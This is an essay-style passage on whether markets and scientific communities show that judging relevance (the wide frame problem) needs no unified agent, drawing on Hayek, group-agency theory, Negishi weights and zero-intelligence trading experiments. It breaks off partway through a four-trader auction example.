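# Markets and scientific communities as evidence that relevance needs no single agent

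## The problem of relevance and the argument from markets and science

In a market, many people buy and sell, and prices move with what sellers ask and what buyers will pay. A scientific community is a looser arrangement, in which researchers mostly choose their own problems, publish what they find, and criticise or build on one another's results. Nobody runs either one as a whole, yet effort in both shifts towards some things and away from others. Growers plant less of a crop that has stopped selling, and researchers leave one line of work and crowd into another, without anyone telling them to.

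Some writers on artificial intelligence use markets and scientific communities as evidence on the older question of what a system needs to tell what matters from what does not. They reason that if a market can do this with no goal of its own, then a highly capable system need not be an agent with goals, and engineers might even build one from parts that each do a limited job and have no goals. Critics reply that a market consists of people who want things, and that all the sorting starts from their wants. Both sides can agree on how markets work and still disagree about whether this ability comes from how the market is organized or from what the people in it want.

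### The frame problem

The older question grew out of a technical problem that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met in 1969 while trying to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the rules support only the conclusion that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving a thing also changes its colour. The logician can add a rule for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require close to 100,000. Logicians have since found workable ways to state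 a general default, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed, and this narrow problem is more or less solved.

Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for something wider than its original meaning. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a cupboard and make tea. It stores many facts, including the positions of the cup and the teapot, the date, and the temperature of the room. Once it has taken out the cup, it has to work out which of these facts to revise. The cup's position has changed and the temperature has not, but if a spoon was lying in the cup, the spoon has moved too. If the robot knew nearly as much as a person does and rechecked every fact after every movement, it would never finish making the tea. But a robot that updates only the facts its goal directly involves will lose track of where the spoon is.

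Having the robot check only the relevant facts is difficult because relevance depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is bare where the cup stood. A programmer could write down which facts are relevant in each context, but the robot would still have to recognise the context by picking out the relevant features of its surroundings, which requires a wider context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. Fast lookup does not help either. A search engine can return every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of putting those two words together.

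The relevant facts, options or questions, then, are those that bear on what someone is doing, out of the indefinitely many that one could consider. The frame problem, in its wide sense, is how a system finds these without first checking everything. The rest of the argument depends on another feature of the tea example. When the robot's job changes from tea to cleaning, the relevant facts change even though nothing in the cupboard does. The job sets the standard of relevance, and the robot got the job from its owner, who was thirsty.

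The problem of relevance hardly arises in some domains. The rules of chess, for example, settle in advance what could bear on a program's next move, so the program needs only bounded competence. Open-ended competence is the ability to cope with situations and tasks that nobody listed in advance, such as a broken kettle, a guest who turns out to prefer coffee, or a smell of gas. Dreyfus and others held that the successes of classical AI, which worked with explicit rules and stored sentences, were all of the bounded kind. But newer programs built on large language models can adapt to new situations without separate training for each task, as Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) point out in *Beyond the Sum*. So the ability to handle a wide range of situations does not by itself separate people from machines, and the question of where the standard of relevance comes from remains open for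 both.

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggest that no central process in the brain decides what is relevant. Many specialist processes run in parallel, each contributing what it can, and a shared "global workspace" integrates their contributions into a single sequence. This arrangement is somewhat like a market, and if they are right, a system can divide up the work of judging relevance. But these processes belong to an animal with needs such as hunger, so the proposal leaves open whether the division of labour would still work if nothing in the system, or behind it, needed anything.

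### Goals, concerns and assigned values

The claim that a system works "without a goal" can mean several things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings. A morning fish auction in a harbour town can serve as an example.

A *goal of the whole* would be an aim of the auction itself, beyond the aims of the people in the hall. Feeding the town or keeping the fleet in business would be examples. The auction may have no such aim, even though everyone present wants something.

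A participant's own *concern* is something it wants or needs because its own situation will be better or worse depending on whether it gets that thing. For example, a restaurant owner bids for hake because without fish she would have no lunch trade and would lose the restaurant.

An *assigned value* is a number or rule that someone else gives a participant for deciding what to prefer. The man beside her may not like fish, but he buys for a hotel chain that has told him to take hake at up to nine euros a kilo.

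Finally, a participant may have *no value*. A program that bids at random has no preference among outcomes, and nobody has told it to prefer one.

The categories can overlap in one person. The hotel's buyer follows an assigned value, but he also has a stake of his own, because he will lose his job if he overpays every week. Software following the same instruction would have the assigned value but no stake. The assigned value of nine euros, however, exists because the hotel's guests like hake and pay for it. An experiment in which programs trade on assigned values therefore removes the traders' concerns, but not necessarily all concern.

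The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a related distinction between two kinds of goal in *What Does AI Want?*. He writes that evolved creatures have drives that hold across contexts and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself, whereas digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets that come from their programming. The distinction between wanting something and having a target is useful even for readers who doubt that it fits every present-day program as neatly as he thinks. An outside observer who looks only at the bids may be unable to tell which of the two is behind them.

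### Whether a market is an agent

The argument from markets requires that a market as a whole has no goal, which needs to be shown because groups can have goals. The best-known account of group agency is that of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes it, three conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency: representational states, which amount to beliefs about how things are; motivational states, which amount to desires or preferences about how things should be; and a capacity to process these states and act on them. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* refers more cautiously to "at least three conditions". In his example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen.

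Companies, courts, universities, churches and states can meet these conditions. A brewery, for example, has sales forecasts, a profit target that its board adopted, and staff who carry out the board's decisions. List also argues for treating such agency as real rather than as a figure of speech. If social scientists cannot explain what a firm does without treating it as a goal-directed agent, they have a provisional justification for believing that it is one.

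A market most clearly fails to be an agent because it has no motivational states. Its prices might pass for something like beliefs, since they respond to scarcity (the economist Friedrich Hayek described them as a way of using knowledge scattered among many people). But no state of the wheat market represents how the market would like things to be. When a harvest fails and the price doubles, bakers are worse off and farmers with full barns are better off, but the market has no plans that could go wrong. A market also doesn't act, because the events in it are trades, and each trade is the act of a buyer and a seller. List gives similar examples of collectives that are not group agents, such as the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, workers on strike, and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. In each case only the individuals are agents, even though they jointly bring something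 about.

On List's account, a deeply divided government can still be an agent, as long as treating it as one remains indispensable for explaining what it does. Disagreement is therefore not what disqualifies a market. Markets and science also don't become agents by having agents in them. Firms trade in markets, and universities and funding bodies take part in science. These organizations have budgets and targets, but a physics department can have a goal without physics having one. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described a scientific community whose members adjust their work to one another's results without a board directing them.

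Markets can look like agents because they push back against interference. When a government caps a price, goods run short, queues form, side payments appear, and buyers need time or connections to get what a higher price would have bought. *Is the Invisible Hand an agent?* treats this pushback as a reason to test for agency by looking at persistence, memory, structured response and recovery, without requiring explicit goals. Markets would do rather well on such a test. The essay leaves the question open, but it also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that each person can explain what he or she is doing without mentioning the market's aims, since the buyer still wants flour and the miller still wants money. As long as that explanation suffices, attributing a purpose to the market adds nothing, and the market fails List's test. The account of group agency is itself in dispute. Spiegel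 (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, sets it against the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how human cooperation evolved, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist. That doubt does not weaken the argument here, because if even a brewery is not an agent, a wheat market is certainly not one.

### The argument from precedent

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work for the company Fewsats and want software agents to be able to trade in digital markets, clearly state the idea behind the argument. No single body organises everything that goes into a rocket. Miners, refiners, chip makers and power stations each respond to their own incentives, as do the businesses that feed and house the workers, and the rocket flies. They call this coordination "smarter" than any participant or centralised system could manage. The rocket example does not establish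 the comparison with centralised systems, since states have also built rockets with a good deal of central direction, but the argument requires only that markets can achieve this coordination. The argument runs as follows.

1. Markets and scientific communities sort what matters from what does not, in situations that nobody listed in advance.
2. Neither a market nor a scientific community is a unified agent, that is, a single system with one reasonably consistent set of goals on which it acts.
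3. If a system that is not a unified agent does something, then doing it does not require a unified agent.
4. Therefore, sorting what matters from what does not, in situations that nobody listed in advance, does not require a unified agent.

The argument is valid, and its third premise is hard to deny, since whatever actually happens is possible. List and Pettit's conditions support the second premise. The first needs a qualification, because a market responds only to wants backed by money, and a hungry family with no money does not affect the price of bread. The premise is therefore true only if "what matters" means what matters to those who can take part.

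The conclusion still has some force with that qualification. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people expect a powerful AI to behave as a single unified agent because evolved organisms were the only intelligent systems they had known. A working market is a capable system that does not fit this expectation.

But people who cite markets often want something more:

5. Therefore, engineers could build a system with this competence from parts that pursue nothing of their own.

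The fourth step does not establish that goal-free composition, building a capable system from parts that each do a bounded task and have no aims, is possible. To reach that conclusion, one must also assume that parts without concerns could do equally well whatever the participants' concerns help them do. Existing markets can neither support nor refute this assumption, because the people in them have always wanted things. Such markets show that participants who care are enough, but not whether they are necessary.

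### Two readings of the same facts

Suppose a river floods a town. Within a day, pumps are on the road from forty miles away, some sent by farmers who have never heard of the town. We can describe this in two ways.

On one reading, the arrangement *produced* relevance. Householders with flooded cellars and farmers with idle pumps knew nothing of each other's situation. Once dealers began to offer more for pumps, a pump in a distant barn became relevant to a flooded house, though nobody had worked out that connection beforehand. Trading created the connection, much as many people walking across a field create a path. If this reading is right, the participants' inner workings should matter little, and parts that follow simple rules might be enough to produce relevance.

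On the other reading, the market only passed on the concerns of the people who took part. The pumps moved because people had water in their cellars and wanted it out. The rising price conveyed this concern to the farmers but did not create it. If nobody had minded the water, the pumps would not have mattered, and no trading rule could have made them matter. Enactivists, who hold that things can matter only to a living being that has to keep itself going, take this reading furthest.

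The two descriptions are compatible up to a point. A fact is relevant to something that someone is trying to do, and the market may supply the connection while the householder does the trying. The readings disagree about whether the sorting would continue, and stay good, if the householder's trying were absent or came from somewhere else.

The recent paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models with markets and state bureaucracies. It presents the models as a way for people to draw on what others have accumulated, rather than primarily as intelligent agents. This fits the idea that such arrangements pass things on. But the paper's claim concerns information, and a system could inherit a vast amount of information about what people have found important without anything being important to it.

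The facts of an ordinary market fit both readings. Distinguishing the two readings requires cases in which the participants or their incentives differ, either because someone changed them or for some other reason. Three questions apply to each case.

1. Who supplies the standard of what matters? It may be the participants themselves, an experimenter, a customer at the end of the chain, or the rules of the arrangement.
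2. What happens when someone removes the participants' concerns or replaces them?
3. Does the system find new things that matter, or does it only rank things already known?

Removing traders' values is different from replacing them with assigned ones, and confusing the two can make a single result look like support for either side. If a market still works when its traders follow assigned values, the traders need not care, but whoever assigned the values may still care, in which case the concern has only moved. A market that still works when its traders have no values at all would be stronger evidence that the rules do the sorting. Even then, one would have to ask by whose measure it works, since an observer who scores the trades brings a standard to them.

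Whether a system can discover new options matters because ranking existing ones is easier. An auction can rank ten kinds of fish by price, and a crowd of quite simple bidders could plausibly do the same. But somebody also had to discover that people would eat monkfish, which fishermen used to throw back. A system that can only rank the fish already on sale has the competence of a chess program, which chooses among moves that the rules already define.

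## Hayek's account of prices

The best-known account of how a market sorts what matters came out of a debate about central planning. Around 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that no society could sustain a complex division of labour without prices. Some socialists replied that planners could do the necessary calculations, and Oskar Lange replied that managers could imitate a market. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, treated the problem as one of knowledge. If a single mind knew every resource, technique and preference, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But this knowledge is scattered among many people, in pieces that sometimes contradict each other.

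Much of the knowledge Hayek has in mind concerns passing local circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle or a ship about to sail half empty. Statisticians cannot pass this knowledge on to a planner, because they lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore describes the economic problem as making the best use of resources known to any member of society, "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". He asks how people who already want things can benefit from what others know, which is a different question from how a system could come to want anything.

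### What a user of tin needs to know

Hayek's question is worded almost like the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described 24 years later. A factory manager knows his own surroundings well, but almost any event in the world might affect the decision he ought to make. Hayek asks which of these events are relevant to the manager and how much he needs to know about them.

In Hayek's example, a new use for tin arises somewhere, or a source of tin dries up. A few people know this directly, because they run the new factory or used to buy from the lost mine, and they start buying tin elsewhere. This raises the price and sends other buyers to still other sources, where the price rises too. A sardine canner uses less tinplate because it costs more. Some canners switch to glass or another substitute, which becomes scarcer, so its users look for substitutes in turn. The change spreads to everything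 made of tin and everything that can replace it. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful of them know why.

The canner has learned that some of the tin he used to buy is now worth more to someone else, and roughly how much more. He doesn't need to know who that is, what they want it for, or whether demand has gone up or supply has gone down. Hayek thinks it "very significant" that the cause of the scarcity makes no difference.

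The canner does need some knowledge that he can't get from prices. He may know that a thinner plate will do for sardines, that the glassworks down the road has spare capacity, or that his customers won't accept a smaller tin. A distant event reaches him as a change in one of the few prices he already watches, and he works out what it means for his factory, so nobody has to check everything. Hayek compares the people in a market to an engineer who watches a few dials.

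Hayek's tin example is a thought experiment, with no data from an actual tin market. He grants that the adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well the more rigid they are. One can add that prices reflect only what people trade. A smelter that poisons a river nobody owns may change no price, even if the river matters a great deal to the people who live beside it.

Hayek also argues that even one person in control of a small economy would attach an index number to each scarce resource and work with those numbers, instead of reconsidering all his aims and resources at every adjustment. Each number would sum up how much the resource matters given everything he is trying to do, so it could not be derived from any property of the resource itself. Prices play the same role among many people. If everyone lost the taste for canned food, the price of tin would fall, though the metal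 itself would not have changed.

Trading connected the lost mine with the sardines, but Hayek took people's wants as given, so the tin market fits both readings of the flooded town.

### An exchange economy with two people

A small model shows how much information a price conveys and what information it loses. Trader A owns 10 units of good x, and trader B owns 10 units of good y. They produce nothing and can only trade. A always spends a share *a* of its wealth on x and the rest on y, and B does the same with a share *b*.

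Let p be the price of one unit of x, measured in units of y. A's wealth is then 10p and B's is 10. A spends 10p × *a* on x, which buys 10*a* units. B spends 10*b* on x, which buys 10*b*/p units. The price has to be such that together they want exactly the 10 units of x that exist:

10*a* + 10*b*/p = 10, and therefore p = *b*/(1 − *a*).

At that price they also want exactly the 10 units of y. A ends up with 10*a* units of x and 10*b* units of y, and B gets the rest.

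| *a* | *b* | Price of x in y | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 x and 5 y | 5 x and 5 y |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 5 x and 7.5 y | 5 x and 2.5 y |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 6.7 x and 5 y | 3.3 x and 5 y |
| 1/2 | 1/100 | 0.02 | 5 x and 0.1 y | 5 x and 9.9 y |

The second and third rows illustrate Hayek's point about tin. The price of good x has risen by half, either because B now wants more of it or because A, who owns it, wants to keep more. Nobody can tell from the price which happened. Suppose a third person has too little y to affect the price and always spends 0.03 units of it on x. He gets 0.03 units of x at the old price and 0.02 at the new one, so he cuts his use by a third, which is the right response in either case.

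The last row concerns A. A still wants to spend half its wealth on y, exactly as in the first row. But B has almost lost interest in x, which is all that A has to offer, so A gives up 5 units of x and receives a tenth of a unit of y. The quantity of y that A gets is 10*b*, and *a* does not appear in it. In this economy, then, A cannot get more y by wanting it more. If *a* falls, A offers more x for sale, the price of x drops, and A receives the same amount of y as before. A's want influences the outcome only through what A can offer to someone else. (Drug research neglects the illnesses of people who cannot pay for much the same reason.)

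The shares *a* and *b* are the only source of a standard in the model. The formula is the same whether they describe the participants' own appetites or instructions given to two purchasing agents, so it cannot show whether participants need concerns of their own. It does show that the price depends on some set of preferences, whoever holds them. The model does not cover traders who bid at random, because they have no such shares.

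### Whether a market behaves like one person

Hayek (1968) wanted to keep the word "economy" for orders that serve specified ends, and to call the market order a "catallaxy". In a lecture of the same year, which appeared in English as Hayek (2002), he distinguished sharply between markets and organisations. In an organisation, all members have to serve a single ranking of ends, and only the managers' knowledge affects the decisions. A market serves the various and conflicting ends of all its participants and can use what any of them knows. It therefore does not guarantee that the ends most people consider more important come before the less important ones, which Hayek took to be one of the main reasons people rebel against it.

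This describes how a market reaches its results, but the results might still look as if one person had chosen them. Much of macroeconomics assumes something similar when it replaces a country's millions of consumers with one "representative individual" whose choices match their combined choices. If that were generally legitimate, one could say that a market works like an agent, as List thinks a firm does.

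Economists have shown that it is not generally legitimate. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, sets out the results, which go back to Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu in the 1970s. They concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. If every person is a textbook consumer with consistent preferences, only three properties carry over from each person's excess demand to the total: small changes in prices cause only small changes in demand, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, there is a group of textbook consumers whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above a floor, which can be set as low as one likes.

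A consistent person also never chooses one basket when a second is affordable and then the second when the first is affordable. A group can lose this consistency, as an example with two shoppers shows. Ann lives mainly on rice and Ben on beans, and each has 16 euros a week. In the first week, rice costs 2 euros a bag and beans cost 1. Ann buys 8 bags of rice and no beans, and Ben buys 5 of rice and 6 of beans. In the second week, the prices are swapped. Rice is now cheaper, so Ann can afford beans too and buys 6 bags of rice and 5 of beans. Ben buys 8 of beans and no rice.

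Ann and Ben are each consistent. Ann could not have afforded her second basket in the first week, since it would have cost 17 euros, and Ben could not have afforded his first basket in the second week. But together they bought 13 bags of rice and 6 of beans in the first week, and 6 of rice and 13 of beans in the second. At the first week's prices, the second week's total would have cost 25 of their 32 euros. At the second week's prices, the first week's total would also have cost 25. A single shopper who bought these totals would have chosen each one when the other was cheaper, which no stable set of preferences fits.

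A representative individual exists under special conditions, for example if all consumers have identical preferences and never change the proportions in which they buy things as they get richer. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, later examined when a representative agent can have preferences of the same form as the population's. They found that people's utility must be linear in what they receive, so that an extra unit is worth as much to somebody with plenty as to somebody with little. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy with varied households that could not insure or borrow freely and had to choose between working and not working. They found that a single household could account for the economy's totals only if its utility was unstable or violated the usual assumption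 that extra consumption is worth less and less.

Even where a representative can be found, it may be a poor guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative's choices equal the combined choices of two people. Yet the representative prefers the first of two situations, while both people prefer the second. A change in policy can also affect people differently, so that the old representative no longer matches their combined choices and the economist needs a new one.

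These results strengthen the second premise of the argument from precedent, that a market is not a unified agent. They show that a market is not guaranteed to be as consistent as a unified agent, though a particular market may be. The economy of A and B, for instance, is well behaved and has exactly one price at which supply equals demand for both goods. Kirman also reports work suggesting that variety among people can help make a market consistent. Werner Hildenbrand showed that if each higher income class contains a smaller proportion of the population, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if some individuals buy more.

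The same theorems are a problem for anyone who relies on Hayek's tin example, in which the price of tin moves to where it ought to be. They allow economies that have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and that have no tendency to return to any of them after a disturbance. Kirman adds that everyone in the standard model takes prices as given, so nobody in the model changes them. The theory of competitive equilibrium therefore does not show that trading will lead people to the right prices. An argument that it will has to rely on the rules of actual markets or on facts about who trades in them.

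Kirman mentions a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont, who found that if people's tastes vary widely enough, total demand behaves well and there is a single, stable equilibrium. People need not pursue anything consistently, as long as they stay within their budgets. The theorem covers only one kind of distribution, but like the experiments with programs that bid at random, it suggests that a market can be orderly without its participants pursuing consistent aims.

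### Negishi's weighted sum

A more serious case for a hidden goal comes from Negishi (1960), *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, which proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the participants' utilities. A person's utility is a number for how well off they are with a given basket of goods. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the amount that one more unit of income would add to their utility, so someone to whom extra money makes little difference has a large weight.

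The economy of A and B can serve to check this. People who spend fixed shares behave as if they maximised a logarithmic utility. For A this is *a* ln x + (1 − *a*) ln y, and for B it is the same with *b* in place of *a*. With this form the marginal utility of income is one divided by wealth, so each person's weight is simply his or her wealth, as Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the subject observes. Take *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 3/4. The price is 1.5, so A's wealth is 15 and B's is 10. The sum to maximise is

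15 × (½ ln x_A + ½ ln y_A) + 10 × (¾ ln x_B + ¼ ln y_B).

The best division splits each good between A and B in proportion to each person's weight times share. For x, both products are 7.5, so A and B get 5 units each. For y, they are 7.5 and 2.5, so A gets 7.5 units and B gets 2.5. The second row of the table has the same numbers.

Negishi's proof also shows where the weights come from. If a planner weights A and B equally, the best division gives A 4 units of x and 6.7 of y, and B 6 of x and 3.3 of y. The corresponding price of x is 1.67, so each basket costs 13.3. A's 10 units of x are worth 16.7, but B has only 10 to spend. A market would not produce this division, because B can't afford its basket. Negishi's procedure raises the weight on anyone with money left over and lowers it on anyone who overspends. He used a fixed-point theorem to prove that there are weights at which everyone's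 budget balances, which in this example are 15 for A and 10 for B. He did not prove that repeating the adjustment would lead to them.

Negishi's result gives a precise form to Hayek's remark that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have arrived at the same solution. Under Negishi's assumptions, it is also impossible to change the outcome to make one person better off without making another worse off. Someone might conclude that a market does have a goal, which is to maximize the weighted sum of people's utilities, and that it only appears to lack a unified agent.

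The weights make it hard to treat the sum as an agent's goal. A goal normally comes before the action and explains it, but here one cannot say what the goal is without knowing what everyone wants and owns. When *b* rises from 1/2 to 3/4, A's weight rises from 10 to 15 and B's stays at 10, although nothing about A has changed. When *b* is 1/100, A's weight is 0.2. An agent would be unlikely to revise how much it cared about one person whenever another person's tastes shifted. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If an economist doubles all the numbers that stand for A's utility, A behaves as before, but A's weight falls from 15 to 7.5. The sum correctly describes the outcome, but it is not a motivational state in List's sense.

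The result supports the view that a market passes on its participants' concerns, because the sum being maximised consists entirely of their utilities. It also shows how the market weights those concerns. According to Equitable Growth's summary, the desires of those with the least need for goods and services get the greatest weight. A market's standard of what matters therefore comes from its participants, but some influence it far more than others.

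Outside a market, people can assign these weights in a computer model. Stanton (2010) found that climate-economics models do this and that most of their users don't know it. The weights make a model that maximises global welfare treat the present distribution of income between the world's regions as fixed, when it would otherwise recommend equalising it. Stanton says that the resulting advice would be optimal only in a world where redistribution was impossible. Equitable Growth objects that even there a good government would count everyone's utility equally. In either case, the model's climate policy recommendations depend on who was rich when the modellers set it up.

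Negishi had to assume that each person's utility is continuous and increasing, and that it can be written so that extra consumption adds less and less. He had to assume that firms do not become more efficient as they grow, that everyone takes prices as given, and that everyone starts with something that has value. He also assumed a fixed list of goods, which excludes what the earlier comparison with chess was about, because participants can only divide up things already on the list.

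### New goods and new uses

Hayek thought that economists who began from a given list of goods missed the main point. In the lecture he argues that people discover through competition which things are goods at all, and how scarce or valuable they are. If somebody knew all this in advance, competition would be a wasteful way of adjusting to it, just as it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew the winner. Prices help by showing people where it is worth looking. Much of a person's knowledge is an ability to spot opportunities. Nobody could write this ability down for a government office, and it is useful only to someone who can tell what others want and how urgently. People also learn by being wrong, as when a fisherman who finds no buyer for a box of sprats tries something else the next day.

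There is less evidence for this than people's confidence in it suggests, and Hayek acknowledged why. If nobody knows the facts beforehand, nobody can tell what proportion of them competition has found. An experimenter could set up a market in which she knew all the facts, but there would then be little to discover, and Hayek thought the experiment would hardly be worth running. That leaves comparisons between whole societies. Hayek believed these strongly favoured competition, but societies also differ in many other ways. Witt's *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) separates Hayek's claim that competition uses dispersed knowledge from his claim that it creates new knowledge through innovation. Hayek's tin example supports only the first claim, because it doesn't explain how the new use for tin arises.

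Israel Kirzner, an economist in the same tradition, tried to fill in the missing step in *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973). His entrepreneur is alert to opportunities that others have overlooked, such as a product whose materials cost less than people would pay for it. Unlike a canner looking for cheaper tin, who knows what he is missing, the entrepreneur notices something that nobody knew was missing. For example, the sale of the first computer mouse created an opportunity to sell mouse pads, which people may not have noticed for a while. Kirzner thought that people tend to notice what it is in their interest to notice, and that the prospect of profit makes them alert. If he is right, a participant's stake helps bring options to mind as well as rank them.

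Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, connect this with the frame problem. Management researchers often picture a firm as a climber who searches a landscape of possible strategies for a high peak, with limited sight, limited time and too many combinations to compare. Felin and colleagues object that this picture assumes all the options already exist. Their example is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, wedge a door open, open a tin of paint, or be tied to a stick to spear fish, and the spear can then be rented out for a share of the catch. The list of uses has no natural order and no end, and no procedure will generate them all. An entrepreneur therefore faces the frame problem in its wide sense, and more computing power would not help, because there is no complete list to compute over.

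From this, Felin and colleagues move towards the conclusion that the human mind is not an algorithm, since people constantly solve the frame problem and computers don't. This does not follow, because a procedure that cannot list every use of a screwdriver might still find a new one. The conclusion requires assuming that an algorithm can only choose from a list its programmer fixed in advance. Felin and colleagues allow that an artificial agent could generate ideas by association or by trial and error, but they call this "scarcely sufficient" to explain economic novelty without showing why. They wrote in 2014, when it was easier to take the limits of computers for granted.

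Felin and colleagues' own main example suggests that finding new uses requires no insight. Some water seeped into the lungs of certain fish, leaving sacs filled partly with air and partly with water. These sacs helped the fish float at a steady depth, and in time they became swim bladders. A swim bladder is also a place where a bacterium might evolve to live. No one intended either development, and natural selection did not act to create a place for the bacterium. Felin and colleagues say explicitly that such novelty needs no mind or purpose.

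This is good evidence that new options need not come from someone looking for them. It is less clear whether it helps the case for parts without concerns. The fish had no plan, but it could drown, starve or leave offspring, and the sacs counted as useful only because of that. In the terms used here, the fish had a need, and hence a concern, even if it had no aim. *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* explains innovation without purpose, but its account still depends on a living thing for which an innovation is good or bad.

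Economists who have taken up this line of thought disagree about how far the biology applies to economies. Kauffman's theory of the "adjacent possible" holds that each new thing makes room for others next to it, as the computer mouse did for the mouse pad. *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026) points out that Kauffman's original theory, about living things, involved no human agency, and that he, the economist Roger Koppl and others later adapted it to goods. In *Creative Evolution in Economics*, Devereaux gives the individual a larger role, arguing that people who search a flat world by its own rules, however rationally, will eventually use up every opportunity in it and never leave it. To get out, somebody has to believe something that cannot be proved inside that world. But a mistake would work just as well, and a program can make mistakes. So the argument shows that discovery requires departures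 from the rules, though not that whoever departs from them has to care about anything.

Prices are of limited help here, because something nobody has sold yet has no price. The first cook to put monkfish on a menu could see from the prices of hake and sole that people would pay for firm white fish, but she had to guess whether they would want monkfish. Her guess might have come from ambition, an accident in the kitchen, or a machine that proposed fish at random, and nothing in Hayek or in Felin and colleagues rules out the machine. It was a good guess because diners liked the fish and ordered it again.

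## Markets of programs that bid at random

An experimenter who knows all the facts can test Hayek's claim that trading puts scattered knowledge to use, though Hayek himself believed experiments on competition were hardly worth running. The experimenter tells each trader one fact, lets them trade, and compares the result with the best possible one, which only she can calculate.

The economist Vernon Smith published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1962. Each buyer received a card showing the most he should pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller's card showed the lowest price she should accept. A buyer whose card showed 100 and who paid 70 counted a profit of 30. Economists call the numbers on the cards induced values, and experimenters usually pay the profits in money, so that people have a reason to act as if they wanted the good that much. The traders used a double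 auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid and an ask match. Nobody saw anyone else's card, but prices soon settled close to the level at which supply equalled demand.

Smith had assigned his traders' values, but not their wish to make a profit or their ability to learn. His result might have depended on those traits or on the rules of the auction. Two later researchers separated these possibilities more or less by accident.

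### A one-line trading program

After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that his students asked him to enter a program against theirs. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single-line program. A seller asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did nothing to increase its earnings.

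They let twelve copies trade with one another. Prices varied more than they had among the students but ended up near the range that theory predicted, 82 to 86 dollars. The programs also achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade (the market's allocative efficiency), the same as the students. The two men assumed that their software was faulty and spent months checking it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

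Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, reported a fuller version of the experiment, which Ladley (2012) describes in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, who knew only their own values or costs. In some markets the traders were graduate business students, who had four minutes to trade. In others they were programs, which had 30 seconds and picked whole-number prices from 1 to 200 at random. One version of the program followed a no-loss rule, so a buyer never bid above its value and a seller never asked less than its cost. The other had no such rule, so a buyer could bid 180 for something with a value of 40. The experiment covered five settings of supply and demand.

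Efficiency was close to 99 percent with the students and with the programs that obeyed the no-loss rule, and about 90 percent with the programs that did not. Profits were more unevenly spread among the unconstrained programs than in the other two groups. Only the students' individual profits tended to move closer to the predicted ones from one trading day to the next, which suggests that this small improvement required memory or strategy. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

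The economist Gary Becker had anticipated part of this in 1962, when he showed that demand falls as the price rises even if consumers choose at random from what they can afford. Suppose many shoppers each have 12 euros and spend a random part of it on apples. They spend 6 euros on average, which buys 6 apples at 1 euro each but only 3 at 2 euros. One shopper may buy more apples after the price rise, but the crowd will buy fewer. Gode and Sunder put random traders into Smith's auction to study how buyers and sellers find each other, which Becker had not done.

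### A market with four traders

A very small market shows how random bids can produce a good result. One buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 40. One seller has a cost of 20 and the other a cost of 80. Each can trade one unit. In the best outcome, the buyer who values the good at 100 buys from the seller whose cost is 20, for a total gain of 80, and the other two do not trade. The price does not affect the total gain, only how the buyer and seller share it.

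The no-loss rule does not guarantee this outcome. If the 40 buyer takes the cheap unit and the 100 buyer takes the expensive one, each trade yields a gain of 20, for a total of 40. Efficiency is then 50 percent, although nobody has made a loss. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a larger example with five buyers and five sellers, in which a pairing where nobody makes a loss achieves only 33 percent.

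Now suppose the four traders choose prices at random under the no-loss rule. In each round, a buyer bids between 0 and its value, and a seller asks between its cost and 100. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, those two trade and leave. The remaining traders then pick new prices. The possible results are as follows.

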